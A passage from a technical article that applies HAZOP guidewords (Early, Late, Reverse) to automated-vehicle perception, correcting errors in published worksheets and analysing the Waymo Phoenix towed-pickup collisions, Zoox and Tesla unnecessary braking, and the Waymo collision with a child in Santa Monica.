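The York row for intermittent lane markings gives only the quantity. Finding the other entries requires a separate calculation using the car's speed, the lane width and the tracker's design. The worksheet is still useful because it shows which quantities need that calculation.

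### Early and Late braking

Early and Late appear only for the system's outputs, which are the brake command and the collision warning. The inputs to those outputs have rows for More, Less, No, Intermittent and Reverse. Errors in input values then become causes of early or late outputs.

The two Early rows have almost the same causes but different consequences.

| | Early collision warning | Early emergency braking |
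|---|---|---|
| Hazard column | The driver responds in time and there is no collision | The car makes an emergency stop too early |
| Consequence | None | Confusion among other drivers or a rear-end collision; in towns, the car may also be difficult to drive |
| Causes | Relative velocity, own speed or own acceleration too high, or distance too low | The same, plus relative velocity with the wrong sign |

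The same error in a radar reading can be harmless in one service and dangerous in another. A driver who hears an early warning can look at the road and decide not to brake, but an early brake command slows the car at once, and the driver behind has to react.

The entry for the early warning should not be blank, though. Other rows in the same worksheet list driver frustration as a consequence of early warnings, and the row for intermittent warnings describes drivers who lose trust in the system and ignore it. A warning that regularly comes too early could have the same effect.

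The scenario form for collision warning also connects the two services. If the driver does not brake after a warning, the system passes the warning to the vehicle controls, which triggers automatic emergency braking. The car might therefore brake even when the driver rightly ignores an early warning, which can lead to a rear-end collision.

Applying Late only to outputs can miss delays in the inputs. Some of these delays do show up as errors in value. If a distance reading takes 0.3 seconds to reach the braking software and the distance is shrinking by 20 metres a second, the reading is six metres too high when it arrives. A team could find this problem under More.

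Late detection of a vehicle or pedestrian is harder to find, because there is no distance value to be wrong until the detector reports the object. The row for late braking lists four causes, all of them errors in a reported speed, distance or acceleration. It omits late detection, although Molloy and McDermid give late identification of a pedestrian as their real example of Late earlier in the paper. A team could cover late detection by adding "detection of an object ahead" as a parameter and applying Early and Late to it.

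### An error in the distance rows

The emergency-braking worksheet contradicts itself about distance. In one row, a distance that is too high causes the brake command to come too early, but in another it is listed as one of the causes of late braking. The rows for a distance that is too low contradict each other in the opposite way, and the collision-warning worksheet has the same problem.

A simple braking rule can show which is right. A car travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary vehicle starts emergency braking when the time to collision, calculated from the reported distance, falls to 1.5 seconds. That happens at a reported distance of 30 metres. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 29 metres to stop.

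| Reported distance | Actual distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 metres | The car stops about 1 metre short |
| 10 metres too high | 20 metres | The car hits the vehicle at about 39 km/h |
| 10 metres too low | 40 metres | The car stops about 11 metres short |

Overestimating the distance makes the car brake half a second late, so the later row is correct. The cruise-control worksheet also has the right direction, because overestimating the distance there brings the car too close to the vehicle ahead.

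The mistake probably came from copying the consequences for relative velocity into the distance rows, which list them in the same order. A relative velocity that is too high causes early braking. If the radar in this example reported 25 metres a second instead of 20, braking would start at 37.5 metres. A distance that is too high causes late braking instead. In that row, the error is only in the column after "Hazard". The "Hazard" column itself is compatible with late braking, as it describes a system that accepts a higher closing speed than it should.

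The faulty rows list driver frustration as the consequence of overestimating the distance and a collision as the consequence of underestimating it. A team that relied on these rows would prioritize the wrong error and, if it had to choose, might tune the sensor to overestimate, which is the dangerous direction.

The tables contain other apparent copying errors. In the row for a lane curvature that is too low, the deviation describes one that is too high. The Reverse row for predicted curvature describes current curvature instead, has that description in the wrong column, and lists no hazard. In the cruise-control worksheet, the consequence listed for losing the car's own acceleration is that forward collision warning stops working.

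Guiochet observes that a HAZOP study depends greatly on the analyst's ability and how team members interact. A careful colleague might well notice that the distance rows are wrong, but 94 deviations with repetitive wording are easy to skim. A more reliable check would compare the rows in both directions. If an input row gives late braking as its consequence, that input should appear among the causes of late braking, and any input listed as a cause of late braking should have a row that gives late braking as its consequence.

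This check would expose another omission. The row for reversed relative velocity lists a brake command that never comes as a possible effect, but the row for that failure does not list reversed relative velocity as a cause. It appears under Early and Late instead, although braking would be late rather than absent only if the sign became correct in time. A short program could find every mismatch of this kind if the team used the same names for parameters and guidewords throughout.

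### Objections and limits

Molloy and McDermid expect some readers to object that competent designers or their suppliers would find these problems anyway. They reply that the analysis would then confirm that a component suits its purpose, and that malfunctions in cars on the road show that some problems get through. These malfunctions are good evidence that existing practice misses problems, but weaker evidence for HAZOP, because the paper does not establish which analyses the manufacturers had carried out or whether a worksheet would have changed the design.

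The number of combinations is another concern. Applying all ten guidewords to all 20 parameters would produce 200 deviations and, with three types of road, 600 entries. Molloy and McDermid recommend skipping guidewords that add nothing new and describing the system at a suitable level of detail. The published tables have fewer than half of the possible deviations, which makes the work more manageable but leaves out some that matter, such as late detection.

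For industrial systems, Molloy and McDermid propose sharing the work between manufacturers, as happens with civil aircraft. Engineers already have lists of hazards for standard aircraft functions and extend them when a design is new. Their example is the Airbus A380, whose steerable landing-gear wheels create a new hazard to add to the list: landing with the wheels out of line with the direction of travel. Car makers could likewise share an analysis of cruise control and adapt it to each model.

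Sharing analyses should work well for hazards and consequences, because late braking is dangerous in any car. Causes will be harder to share, since they depend on the particular camera, neural network and training images. Molloy and McDermid leave open whether the shared analyses should cover whole services or smaller manoeuvres, such as changing lane or crossing a roundabout.

The tables do not distinguish between operating modes. Underestimating the closing speed has different effects when cruise control is pulling away from a standstill than when it is holding a motorway speed. Molloy and McDermid accept that the worksheets need a column for operating mode. With two modes, the 282 existing combinations of deviation and road type would become 564.

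Modes can also be part of the solution. A derived requirement might be that the car switches to a slower form of cruise control when rain or snow impairs its sensors. The car would first have to recognise the impairment, possibly by monitoring the light that scatters back to a lidar, because changes in the noise pattern can indicate rain or fog.

Each worksheet covers only one type of sensor. Molloy and McDermid justify analysing sensors separately by arguing that they fail in different ways and that one sensor can then make up for another's weakness. For example, neural networks can be susceptible to some of the geometric illusions that deceive people, and a sensor that measures distance directly may overcome them.

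Separate worksheets are less suited to combined failures. Molloy and McDermid expect many faults to affect several parts of the system at once, and leave these for further study. Even unrelated faults can interact. Suppose the software accepts an object only if both camera and radar report it, and a requirement allows each sensor to miss no more than three consecutive frames. The camera misses the object in frames 3 and 4, and the radar misses it in frames 5 and 6. Each sensor meets the requirement, but the object disappears from the world model for four consecutive frames.

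## Reverse: the pickup truck towed backwards in Phoenix, 2023

On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix, Arizona, hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards. In the York worksheets, Reverse covers a curvature, speed or distance with the wrong sign. The pickup really was travelling backwards, so a car that reported this correctly would have made no sign error, even though the case looks like a natural example of Reverse.

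### The collisions and the recall

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), its filing with the US road safety regulator, describes the tow truck driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup stuck out at an angle behind it, partly in the turn lane and partly in the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car coming up behind in that travel lane hit the pickup with its front left. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup in much the same way.

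Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-7013* (2024) gives the first car's speed as 35 mph (56 km/h), and its *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-6878* (2023) gives the second car's as 23 mph (37 km/h). The recall filing describes both relative speeds as low, so the pickup must have been moving almost as fast as the cars. The weather was clear and the gap probably closed slowly, so it is unlikely that the cars detected the truck too late.

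Neither car had riders and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which led the company's software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall followed in February and covered 444 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The regulator, NHTSA (2024), summarised the defect as inaccurate prediction of a towed vehicle's movement.

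### Which value was wrong?

A vehicle's heading is the direction its front points, and its velocity is the speed and direction of its movement. In ordinary traffic the two directions nearly agree, so software can use one to estimate the other. The pickup truck in Phoenix was being towed backwards, so its heading was nearly opposite to its direction of movement.

According to the recall filing, the pickup's rearmost axle also had a significant steering angle. A pickup steers with its front wheels, which are at the back when it is towed backwards. The turned wheels would have kept pushing the trailing end to one side, so the pickup never swung into line behind the tow truck.

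At least three errors could have led to a wrong predicted path:

| Error | Likely source | Guideword |
|---|---|---|
| The pickup's heading is reversed | Detector | Reverse |
| The pickup's velocity is reversed | Tracker | Reverse |
| Heading and velocity are correct, but the predicted path is wrong | Prediction | Other than |

A reversed velocity is the least likely explanation. The world model would have shown a pickup driving towards the car in the car's lane, and the car should have braked hard. In its report on the first collision, however, Waymo described the car as proceeding straight.

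A reversed heading is harder to rule out. The pickup's leading end was attached to the tow truck in the turn lane, and its trailing end was in the travel lane. If the car had mistaken the pickup's rear for its front, the pickup would have looked like an ordinary truck driving forwards and steering left out of the travel lane. The car might then have expected the lane to clear.

The same expectation could have arisen even if every reported value was correct. Software that recognises one vehicle towing another might predict that the towed vehicle will swing into line, as trailers usually do. Waymo's filing doesn't specify the predicted path, but its wording fits this explanation best. The filing defines the defect in terms of a towed vehicle that persistently fails to track behind the towing vehicle, and mentions no error in the reported heading.

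On this evidence, a team would record the software's deviation as Other than, applied to the predicted path, rather than as Reverse. If the designers place prediction in the Decide stage, the world model may have been correct, and the problem would fall under York's companion method for analysing decisions.

Reverse could still have helped a team anticipate the collisions. By applying it to "direction of travel relative to heading", the team would consider what happens when a vehicle moves opposite to the way it faces. Reversing cars and vehicles towed backwards are obvious examples, and the team could add them to its driving scenarios.

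Recent research predictors still have trouble telling whether a vehicle will move forwards or backwards. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a car that reversed on a two-way road when the predictor expected it to drive forwards. In a second failure, a car stood at an angle that suggested it was backing into a parking space. The predictor expected it to reverse, but it moved forwards. The predictor in *Addressing Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also predicted common forward driving patterns when a vehicle reversed.

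A Cruise collision nine months before Phoenix also involved two joined bodies, but there the error reached the world model. In San Francisco, an articulated bus pulled out ahead of a driverless Cruise car, and the bus's rear section then blocked the car's view of its front section. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software wrongly determined that the hidden front section was still moving forwards and would pull the rear section along. The bus was in fact slowing down, and the car braked too late to avoid hitting it. Because the software was wrong about the bus's present motion as well as its future path, this was a hazardous internal system state.

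A derived requirement to compare each predicted path with what the object does next could cover several of these causes. If the pickup had not swung into line after a second, say, the software would instead predict that it would continue as before. The Phoenix pickup held its angle long enough for two cars to hit it, so such a check would have had time to work. Waymo's filing gives the dates of its fix but does not describe it.

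### How a detector gets a heading backwards

Detectors sometimes report that a vehicle is facing the wrong way, though this may not have happened in Phoenix. Cui, Chou and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit studied the problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Vehicle Orientation Estimation for Joint Detection-Prediction Models* (2020). Lidar records a vehicle as a set of points, and the front and rear can look alike, especially when the vehicle is far away and returns few points.

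How developers encode the angle can make this worse. Some detectors output the sine and cosine of twice the heading. A car at 30 degrees and one at 210 degrees then have identical targets, because doubling gives 60 and 420 degrees, which are the same direction. Other detectors learn from the sine of the difference between the predicted and true headings. The sine of 180 degrees is zero, so training does not penalise a complete flip.

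Developers accept this ambiguity because it helps the detector find vehicles and draw accurate boxes. When Cui and colleagues used an encoding that distinguished front from rear, average precision, a standard detection score, fell from 60.8 to 57.1. They suggest that large penalties for flipped boxes used up learning capacity the network needed for detection.

With the doubled angle, the average error was 1.7 degrees if a flip counted as correct and 59.9 degrees if it counted as an error. If nearly all errors were either very small or close to 180 degrees, the predicted heading was backwards for about a third of the vehicles. Cui and colleagues added an output for the probability of a flip. This cut the average error, with flips counted, to 9.6 degrees, or about one flip in 22 vehicles on the same assumption, and kept average precision at 60.7. *Real-Time And Robust 3D Object Detection with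 Roadside LiDARs* (2022) similarly uses a separate classifier for front and back.

Most of the remaining flips involved stationary vehicles. For moving vehicles, the new method's average error was 2.2 degrees, because the direction of motion is a strong clue to where the front is. For a truck travelling backwards, that clue suggests that the rear is the front.

Some developers build the same assumption into training. *MC-DeTra* (2026) trains a detector to align each vehicle's heading with its predicted movement whenever that movement exceeds half a metre. This suits most traffic, but it would push the correct heading of a pickup being towed backwards towards the opposite direction. The detector also learns from labelled headings, which would counter this effect if the training set contained enough such vehicles. *MCTrack* (2024) distinguishes the heading that perception provides from one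 calculated from velocity. A persistent difference of nearly 180 degrees between them could indicate that a vehicle is reversing or being towed backwards, or that one of the two values is wrong.

Trackers can also correct flips, since a car cannot turn round in a tenth of a second, but the result depends on which heading they turn. The tracker in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) turns the stored heading by 180 degrees when it differs from the new detection by more than 90 degrees, so a single flipped detection can flip the track. The tracker in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) turns the new detection instead. An isolated flip then doesn't affect the track, but if the first detection was backwards, the tracker will turn later correct ones backwards too.

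An object's estimated heading can also be reversed only intermittently. *Sparse3DTrack* (2026) shows a car, seen almost side-on by a camera, whose estimated heading flips by 180 degrees during the sequence. A HAZOP team could discuss this error under both Reverse and Intermittent.

### What the benchmarks count

Many detector tests do not detect a flipped heading. Average precision, or AP, combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. A report usually counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough or if the centres of the two boxes are close enough. Turning a box by 180 degrees changes neither its overlap nor its centre.

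*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, therefore proposed average precision weighted by heading, or APH. Each correct detection receives a weight of

1 − min(|d|, 2π − |d|) / π

where d is the difference between the reported and true headings in radians. (The paper's printed formula omits the "1 −", which would give a perfect heading no credit.) A correct heading scores 1, a heading 90 degrees out scores 0.5 and a complete flip scores 0.

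KITTI, an older driving dataset, has a metric called average orientation similarity, which also gives a flipped box zero. The nuScenes dataset matches objects by the distance between their centres and measures orientation separately, so anyone who reads only its AP will miss the flips. *Contour Errors* (2025) criticises centre-distance matching because it accepts a detection whatever its heading.

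The gap between AP and APH gives a rough measure of heading errors. *STELLAR* (2026), which describes a large detector that combines several types of sensor, reports these results for the easier objects in the Waymo dataset:

| Class | AP | APH | Share of AP lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 84.3 | 83.9 | 0.5% |
| Cyclists | 88.2 | 87.2 | 1.1% |
| Pedestrians | 87.5 | 84.7 | 3.2% |

If every heading error were a complete flip, the last column would be roughly the share of detected objects whose predicted heading was backwards. Small errors also reduce APH, so the real share of flips is probably lower.

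Older detectors did much worse on people. *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026) reports that PointPillars loses about a fifth of its AP for pedestrians when heading is scored. Using several frames also reduces the loss. The detector HEDNet loses 5.2% with one frame and 3.1% with four, probably because the extra frames show which way a person is moving.

Camera-based detectors have larger errors. *Leveraging Vision-Based Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) reduced the mean orientation error on another dataset, Argoverse 2, from 0.668 to 0.641 radians, which is still about 37 degrees. But this figure is an average over 26 object classes and does not separate flips from smaller errors.

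In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) tested how heading errors affect driving by giving a planner in a simulator the true positions of other road users but rotated headings. The planner's driving score fell from 0.93 to 0.85 with an error of 7.5 degrees and to 0.65 with an error of 45 degrees, while average precision (AP) stayed at 100. They did not test a 180-degree error in the simulator, and a planner may respond to one quite differently, since a flipped box covers the same piece of road.

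None of these scores measures how often a tracker reverses an object's velocity. A pedestrian can face the road while stepping back from it, so a detector could score perfectly on the direction she faces while the tracker wrongly estimates that she is moving toward the road.

### A pedestrian and a parked car

Suppose a pedestrian is 2.8 metres to the side of a car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second. She will enter the path in two seconds. If the tracker reverses the sign of her velocity, the world model predicts that she will be 5.6 metres from the path by then.

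The car is 28 metres from the point where she will cross. As in the earlier street example, it is travelling at 50 km/h and can stop in about 14 metres, so it must start braking within about a second. The outcome depends on when the tracker corrects the sign, assuming the car then brakes at once.

| Sign corrected after | Her actual distance from the path | Distance predicted at the start | Result |
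|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2.1 metres | 3.5 metres | The car stops about 7 metres short |
| 1 second | 1.4 metres | 4.2 metres | The car barely stops in time |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.7 metres | 4.9 metres | The car hits her at about 35 km/h |

As with a reversed closing speed, a check for impossible values would miss this error, but a comparison of successive positions would catch it. After half a second, she is 1.4 metres from where the reversed velocity would place her, which is more than the position error of a good detector. A team could therefore require the tracker to correct a reversed velocity within half a second in this scenario. A higher speed or a wet road would require a stricter limit.

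In the opposite error, which is the York definition's own example of Reverse, the car may brake for no reason.

Suppose the automated vehicle passes a parked, empty car and its detector gets the car's heading wrong by 180 degrees. The box still covers the same space, and the parked car's speed is zero. Its predicted position is therefore correct whichever way it faces, and the automated vehicle can steer past it as usual.

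Tanaka and colleagues found the same contrast between moving and stationary objects in their calculations. They adjusted AP to allow for an object's movement while the detector processes a frame. With a delay of a tenth of a second, a flipped heading cut the score for a moving object from 1.0 to 0.25, while the score for an almost stationary object stayed at 1.0.

Software could not safely correct the parked car's error by assuming that parked cars face the same way as traffic in the nearest lane. *Sparse3DTrack* includes a real car parked on the right side of the road but facing the approaching vehicle. The flip could also become dangerous if the parked car started to pull out, because the software might expect it to leave in the wrong direction.

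## Early: Zoox and Tesla vehicles that braked without need

Detecting an object sooner is usually an advantage, so Early is a deviation only when it triggers an unnecessary response, such as braking hard for an object that is still far away. Early braking is easy to confuse with two other errors that look the same to a driver close behind. One is a false positive, which the York list covers under the guideword As well as. The other is an overreaction, in which the world model is correct but the decision stage brakes unnecessarily or too hard.

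A team can separate them by asking whether the same braking would have been right a little later. If a slow truck is 400 metres ahead, the car will eventually have to slow down, so braking now is Early. Braking for a shadow mistaken for a truck would be wrong at any time, and so would braking for a real cyclist who never enters the car's path. This reading is stricter than York's, but it helps a team choose the right remedy.

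### Two motorcyclists behind Zoox vehicles

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, tests its software in converted Toyota Highlanders with safety drivers. Zoox's chronology for the US regulator describes two collisions in April 2024. In Las Vegas, a Highlander braked hard for a bicyclist next to it, and a motorcyclist speeding up behind it, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Highlander and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. The software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car.

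According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), both collisions happened in daylight while the cars were driving themselves, and both riders had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. Zoox argued that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the likely harm was small, but it filed a recall of 258 vehicles in March 2025. It had finished updating their software in November 2024.

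NHTSA closed the investigation on 31 March 2025. Its closing summary, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), found that hard braking had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. The summary does not describe the two collisions missing from Zoox's chronology. It quotes two explanations from the recall: the software "may have reacted over-cautiously" and "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision".

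The first explanation fits the Las Vegas case. The bicyclist was real, and Claims Journal (2025) describes the recalled fault as involving a bicyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software got the bicyclist's position wrong. If she was about to cross in front of the car, some braking was right but the software braked too hard; otherwise, it had no reason to brake. Overreaction is the better label in both cases, although Zoox has not published the world model that would settle the question.

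In San Francisco, the motorcycle was also real, but the software predicted its path incorrectly. A team would record this as "Other than", as with the towed pickup in Phoenix. Braking was a strange response because the motorcycle was behind the vehicle, and braking closes the gap. It would make sense if the software predicted that the motorcycle would cut in ahead, but Zoox does not specify the predicted path.

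Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred after April 2024. Its test drivers have since complained of other hard braking. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* summarizes a TechCrunch investigation in which Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist, which would be false positives. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, drivers said the Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. One employee described abrupt stops when the entire system shut down, which can happen without a perception error. Zoox says it fixed the defect behind the 2025 recall.

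### Complaints about Tesla cars

In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints that Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y braked suddenly on highways while driver-assistance features were on. Owners called it phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counted 354 complaints over nine months. By May, NHTSA (2022) had received 758.

The agency closed the case, which by then covered 695,000 cars, on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act. The closing summary, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical event as a loss of 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions and cited a "low demonstrated hazard", but added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

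Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) links the fall to software updates that Tesla released in February and March 2022. That is plausible, but complaints are a poor measure of how often the cars braked without need. NHTSA found that complaints rose around the time of news coverage and its own announcement, so some of the fall may reflect fading attention.

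NHTSA did not establish a single cause, but it reported that many owners described sunny conditions with shadows on the road, and that some of the data matched Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Both observations suggest false positives. A shadow can look like an object to a camera but returns no radar echo, so removing the radar removed a possible check on the cameras.

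Other complaints involved real vehicles. In a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), about a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways, for example with an oncoming truck in the distance. If the truck stayed in its own lane, the car did not need to brake. The software may have placed the truck in the wrong lane, predicted that it would cross the centre line, or reacted too strongly.

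The clearest candidate for Early is an owner's account in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11481352*. The car braked in a 70 mph zone with a truck 12 to 15 seconds ahead, or about 375 to 470 metres. If the truck was travelling the same way at 55 mph, the car would have taken about a minute to catch up with it, so slowing would have been right later. The evidence is still weak, because the owner also reported braking on flat roads with no vehicle ahead, and NHTSA does not verify complaints.

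In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla to list the "target detected" for each reported event, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The closing summary does not include the answers. The request also mentions 148 video clips "determined to be false positive slowdowns". That phrase classifies the braking as unnecessary but does not specify whether the detected object was real.

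The cause is much clearer in a separate Tesla recall from October 2021. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), a software update could break communication between two computer chips, which made the neural networks processing video run less consistently. The networks could output negative velocities for other vehicles, triggering false collision warnings and emergency braking. The recall covered 11,704 cars. Tesla began installing a fix within two days and knew of no crashes.

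This was an instance of Reverse. Suppose a Tesla and the car 60 metres ahead are both travelling at 30 metres a second, so the gap between them is constant. If the software reports the other car's velocity as minus 30 metres a second, the two appear to be closing at 60 metres a second, with one second to collision. The York worksheet lists a reversed relative velocity among the causes of early emergency braking, but in this case braking later would also have been wrong. The fault lay in the link between the chips, so more training images would not have helped.

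### Different faults, different requirements

The table gives a requirement that a team might derive for each fault. The numbers are illustrative.

| Fault | Example | Derived safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Early response to a real object | A slower truck 400 metres ahead | The car shall brake only gently while the time to collision is more than six seconds |
| False positive | A shadow reported as an obstacle | The system shall confirm no more than one phantom object in the car's path per 10,000 kilometres |
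| Overreaction to a correct world model | A bicyclist beside the car who stays there | The car shall not brake hard for an object unless its predicted path crosses the car's |

Choosing the wrong requirement can make the car more dangerous. If engineers respond to the Las Vegas collision by raising the detector's confidence threshold, the car may still brake for that bicyclist, but it will take longer to detect other bicyclists, including some who do ride into its path. A rule about predicted paths, in turn, won't stop the car from braking for a shadow that the detector reports as an object directly ahead.

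### Earlier detection and false alarms

Lowering the confidence threshold or confirming objects after fewer frames makes detection earlier but lets through more phantoms.

Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second. With a low threshold, the detector reports a visible pedestrian in 90% of frames and a phantom in the car's path in 1% of frames. With a high threshold, the figures are 60% and 0.1%. The tracker confirms an object after two or three consecutive detections. For simplicity, each frame's result is independent of the others and every phantom appears in the same place.

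If p is the chance of detecting the pedestrian in a frame and n is the number of consecutive detections required, the average number of frames until confirmation is

(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ)

There are 36,000 frames in an hour, so if q is the chance of a phantom in a frame, the tracker confirms about 36,000(1 − q)qⁿ phantoms an hour. As in the earlier street example, the pedestrian becomes visible 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, so the car must start braking within 0.8 seconds.

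| Threshold | Detections required | Average delay | Pedestrians confirmed too late | Phantoms confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 0.13 seconds | 0.02% | 3.6 an hour |
| Low | 3 | 0.27 seconds | 0.9% | One in 28 hours |
| High | 2 | 0.34 seconds | 7% | One in 28 hours |
| High | 3 | 0.81 seconds | 34% | One in 28,000 hours |

The strictest setting almost eliminates phantoms but confirms a third of pedestrians too late. The most permissive setting produces a phantom every 17 minutes and almost never misses the deadline. The two middle rows produce phantoms at the same rate, but the one with the high threshold confirms pedestrians late about eight times as often. Engineers should therefore choose the threshold and the number of frames together.

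Real phantoms are harder to filter than these. A shadow that produces a false detection in one frame will probably produce another in the next. At the low threshold, 1% of frames contain a phantom, which is 360 frames an hour. If they come from shadows that each last a full second, there are 36 shadows an hour, and the tracker confirms every one whether it requires two detections or three. Requiring the third detection then delays the response to pedestrians without reducing false alarms.

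Braking in stages can ease the trade-off. The car might brake at 2 metres per second squared after the first detection and brake fully once the tracker confirms the object. If the object disappears after 0.3 seconds, the car has lost only about 2 km/h, which a driver behind would hardly notice. If the object is a pedestrian, the car has already begun to slow. This limits unnecessary braking when a false detection is brief, but not when it persists.

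### The vehicle behind

Whether unnecessary braking is hazardous depends mainly on who is following. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) might lose 9 metres a second (20 mph) in two seconds and then hold its new speed, which is within the range that Tesla owners reported. A truck is following at the same initial speed, and its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

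| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Empty road | The passengers get a fright |
| Truck 60 metres behind | The gap shrinks to about 45 metres |
| Truck 10 metres behind | The truck hits the car at a relative speed of about 22 km/h |
| Truck 10 metres behind, and the car's driver stops the braking after one second | The gap shrinks to about 3 metres |

The perception error and the initial braking are the same in every row. One owner drew a similar distinction in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11472431*. The owner called milder events "annoying, but not a safety issue" but feared that a severe one could have been fatal with a vehicle close behind.

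An attentive driver is only a partial safeguard. Both Highlanders in the April 2024 collisions had safety drivers, but the motorcycles still hit them. Zoox's purpose-built robotaxis have no steering wheel or brake pedal, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025), so a passenger could not override the braking as Tesla drivers did.

NHTSA's reasoning about Tesla also depended on context, as it noted that the slowdowns had not reduced the gap to following vehicles enough to cause a collision. That is a reasonable way to prioritize investigations, but a HAZOP team should still record the deviation as hazardous, because the car's designers cannot control how closely other people follow.

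A car with rear-facing sensors could brake less hard for an uncertain detection when a truck is close behind. It should usually still brake fully for a confirmed pedestrian in its path, since a 22 km/h impact from behind is likely to do less harm than hitting a person at speed. That judgement is much harder when a motorcyclist is behind, as in both Zoox collisions.

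## Late: a child struck in Santa Monica, 2026

Late braking endangers people in front of the car. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped vehicles near a school. Waymo says its software detected her immediately. Even if that is right, the detection came too late for the car to stop from its speed at the time.

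### The collision and the investigations

The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator that had video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. The car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger outside the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h) on a dry road in daylight. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead, a large Chevrolet SUV that stood between her and the approaching car.

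The car hit her near its right headlight. She had come from the left, so she had crossed most of the car's width. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the speed at contact as under 6 mph (10 km/h). She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

NHTSA's earlier *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, described the SUV as double-parked. The NTSB's description of a queue is more reliable because it comes from video. Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), also mentions vehicles stopped in the opposite lane. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police said that the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

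The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments before the crash. That is possible, but the distances don't prove it, because a gentle acceleration of about 1 metre per second squared would have taken the car from 15 to 17 mph after it left the school zone. The NTSB doesn't give the car's speed at the zone boundary.

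NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January. It is examining whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, whether Waymo's cars obey posted limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The agency asked for video from 30 seconds before contact, the car's planned paths, and its predictions for other road users. It also asked how Waymo's cars recognise school zones and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers.

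The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report on 3 March. A Reuters story in The Straits Times on 9 November, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentioned NHTSA's January investigation but reported no outcome.

### Late relative to what?

Under the York definition, a detection is Late if it comes later than safe behaviour requires. In its statement, Waymo instead measures from the moment the girl began to emerge from behind the SUV. A detection can be prompt by that measure and still be Late under the York definition, because the system cannot detect someone who is hidden from its sensors.

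Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) turn this distinction into a test in *OnCue*. Their software adds hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to recorded traffic, and controls when each one becomes visible and when it would reach the car. Another program searches a library of 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres for one that avoids a collision. The encounter is "Reactive" if a manoeuvre works when it begins as the hidden road user becomes visible, and "Anticipatory" if the only successful manoeuvres begin earlier, as if the obstruction were transparent.

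A HAZOP team could use the same distinction to decide what to require. For a Reactive encounter, the team can require faster detection, confirmation or braking. No improvement to the detector is enough for an Anticipatory encounter, so the team has to require the car to limit its speed or stay further from the obstruction.

A hazardous internal system state can also occur when every sensor works, for example if the world model represents the space behind an SUV as empty when a child is there. Marking that space as unknown would give the decision stage a basis for slowing the vehicle.

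### From first visibility to braking

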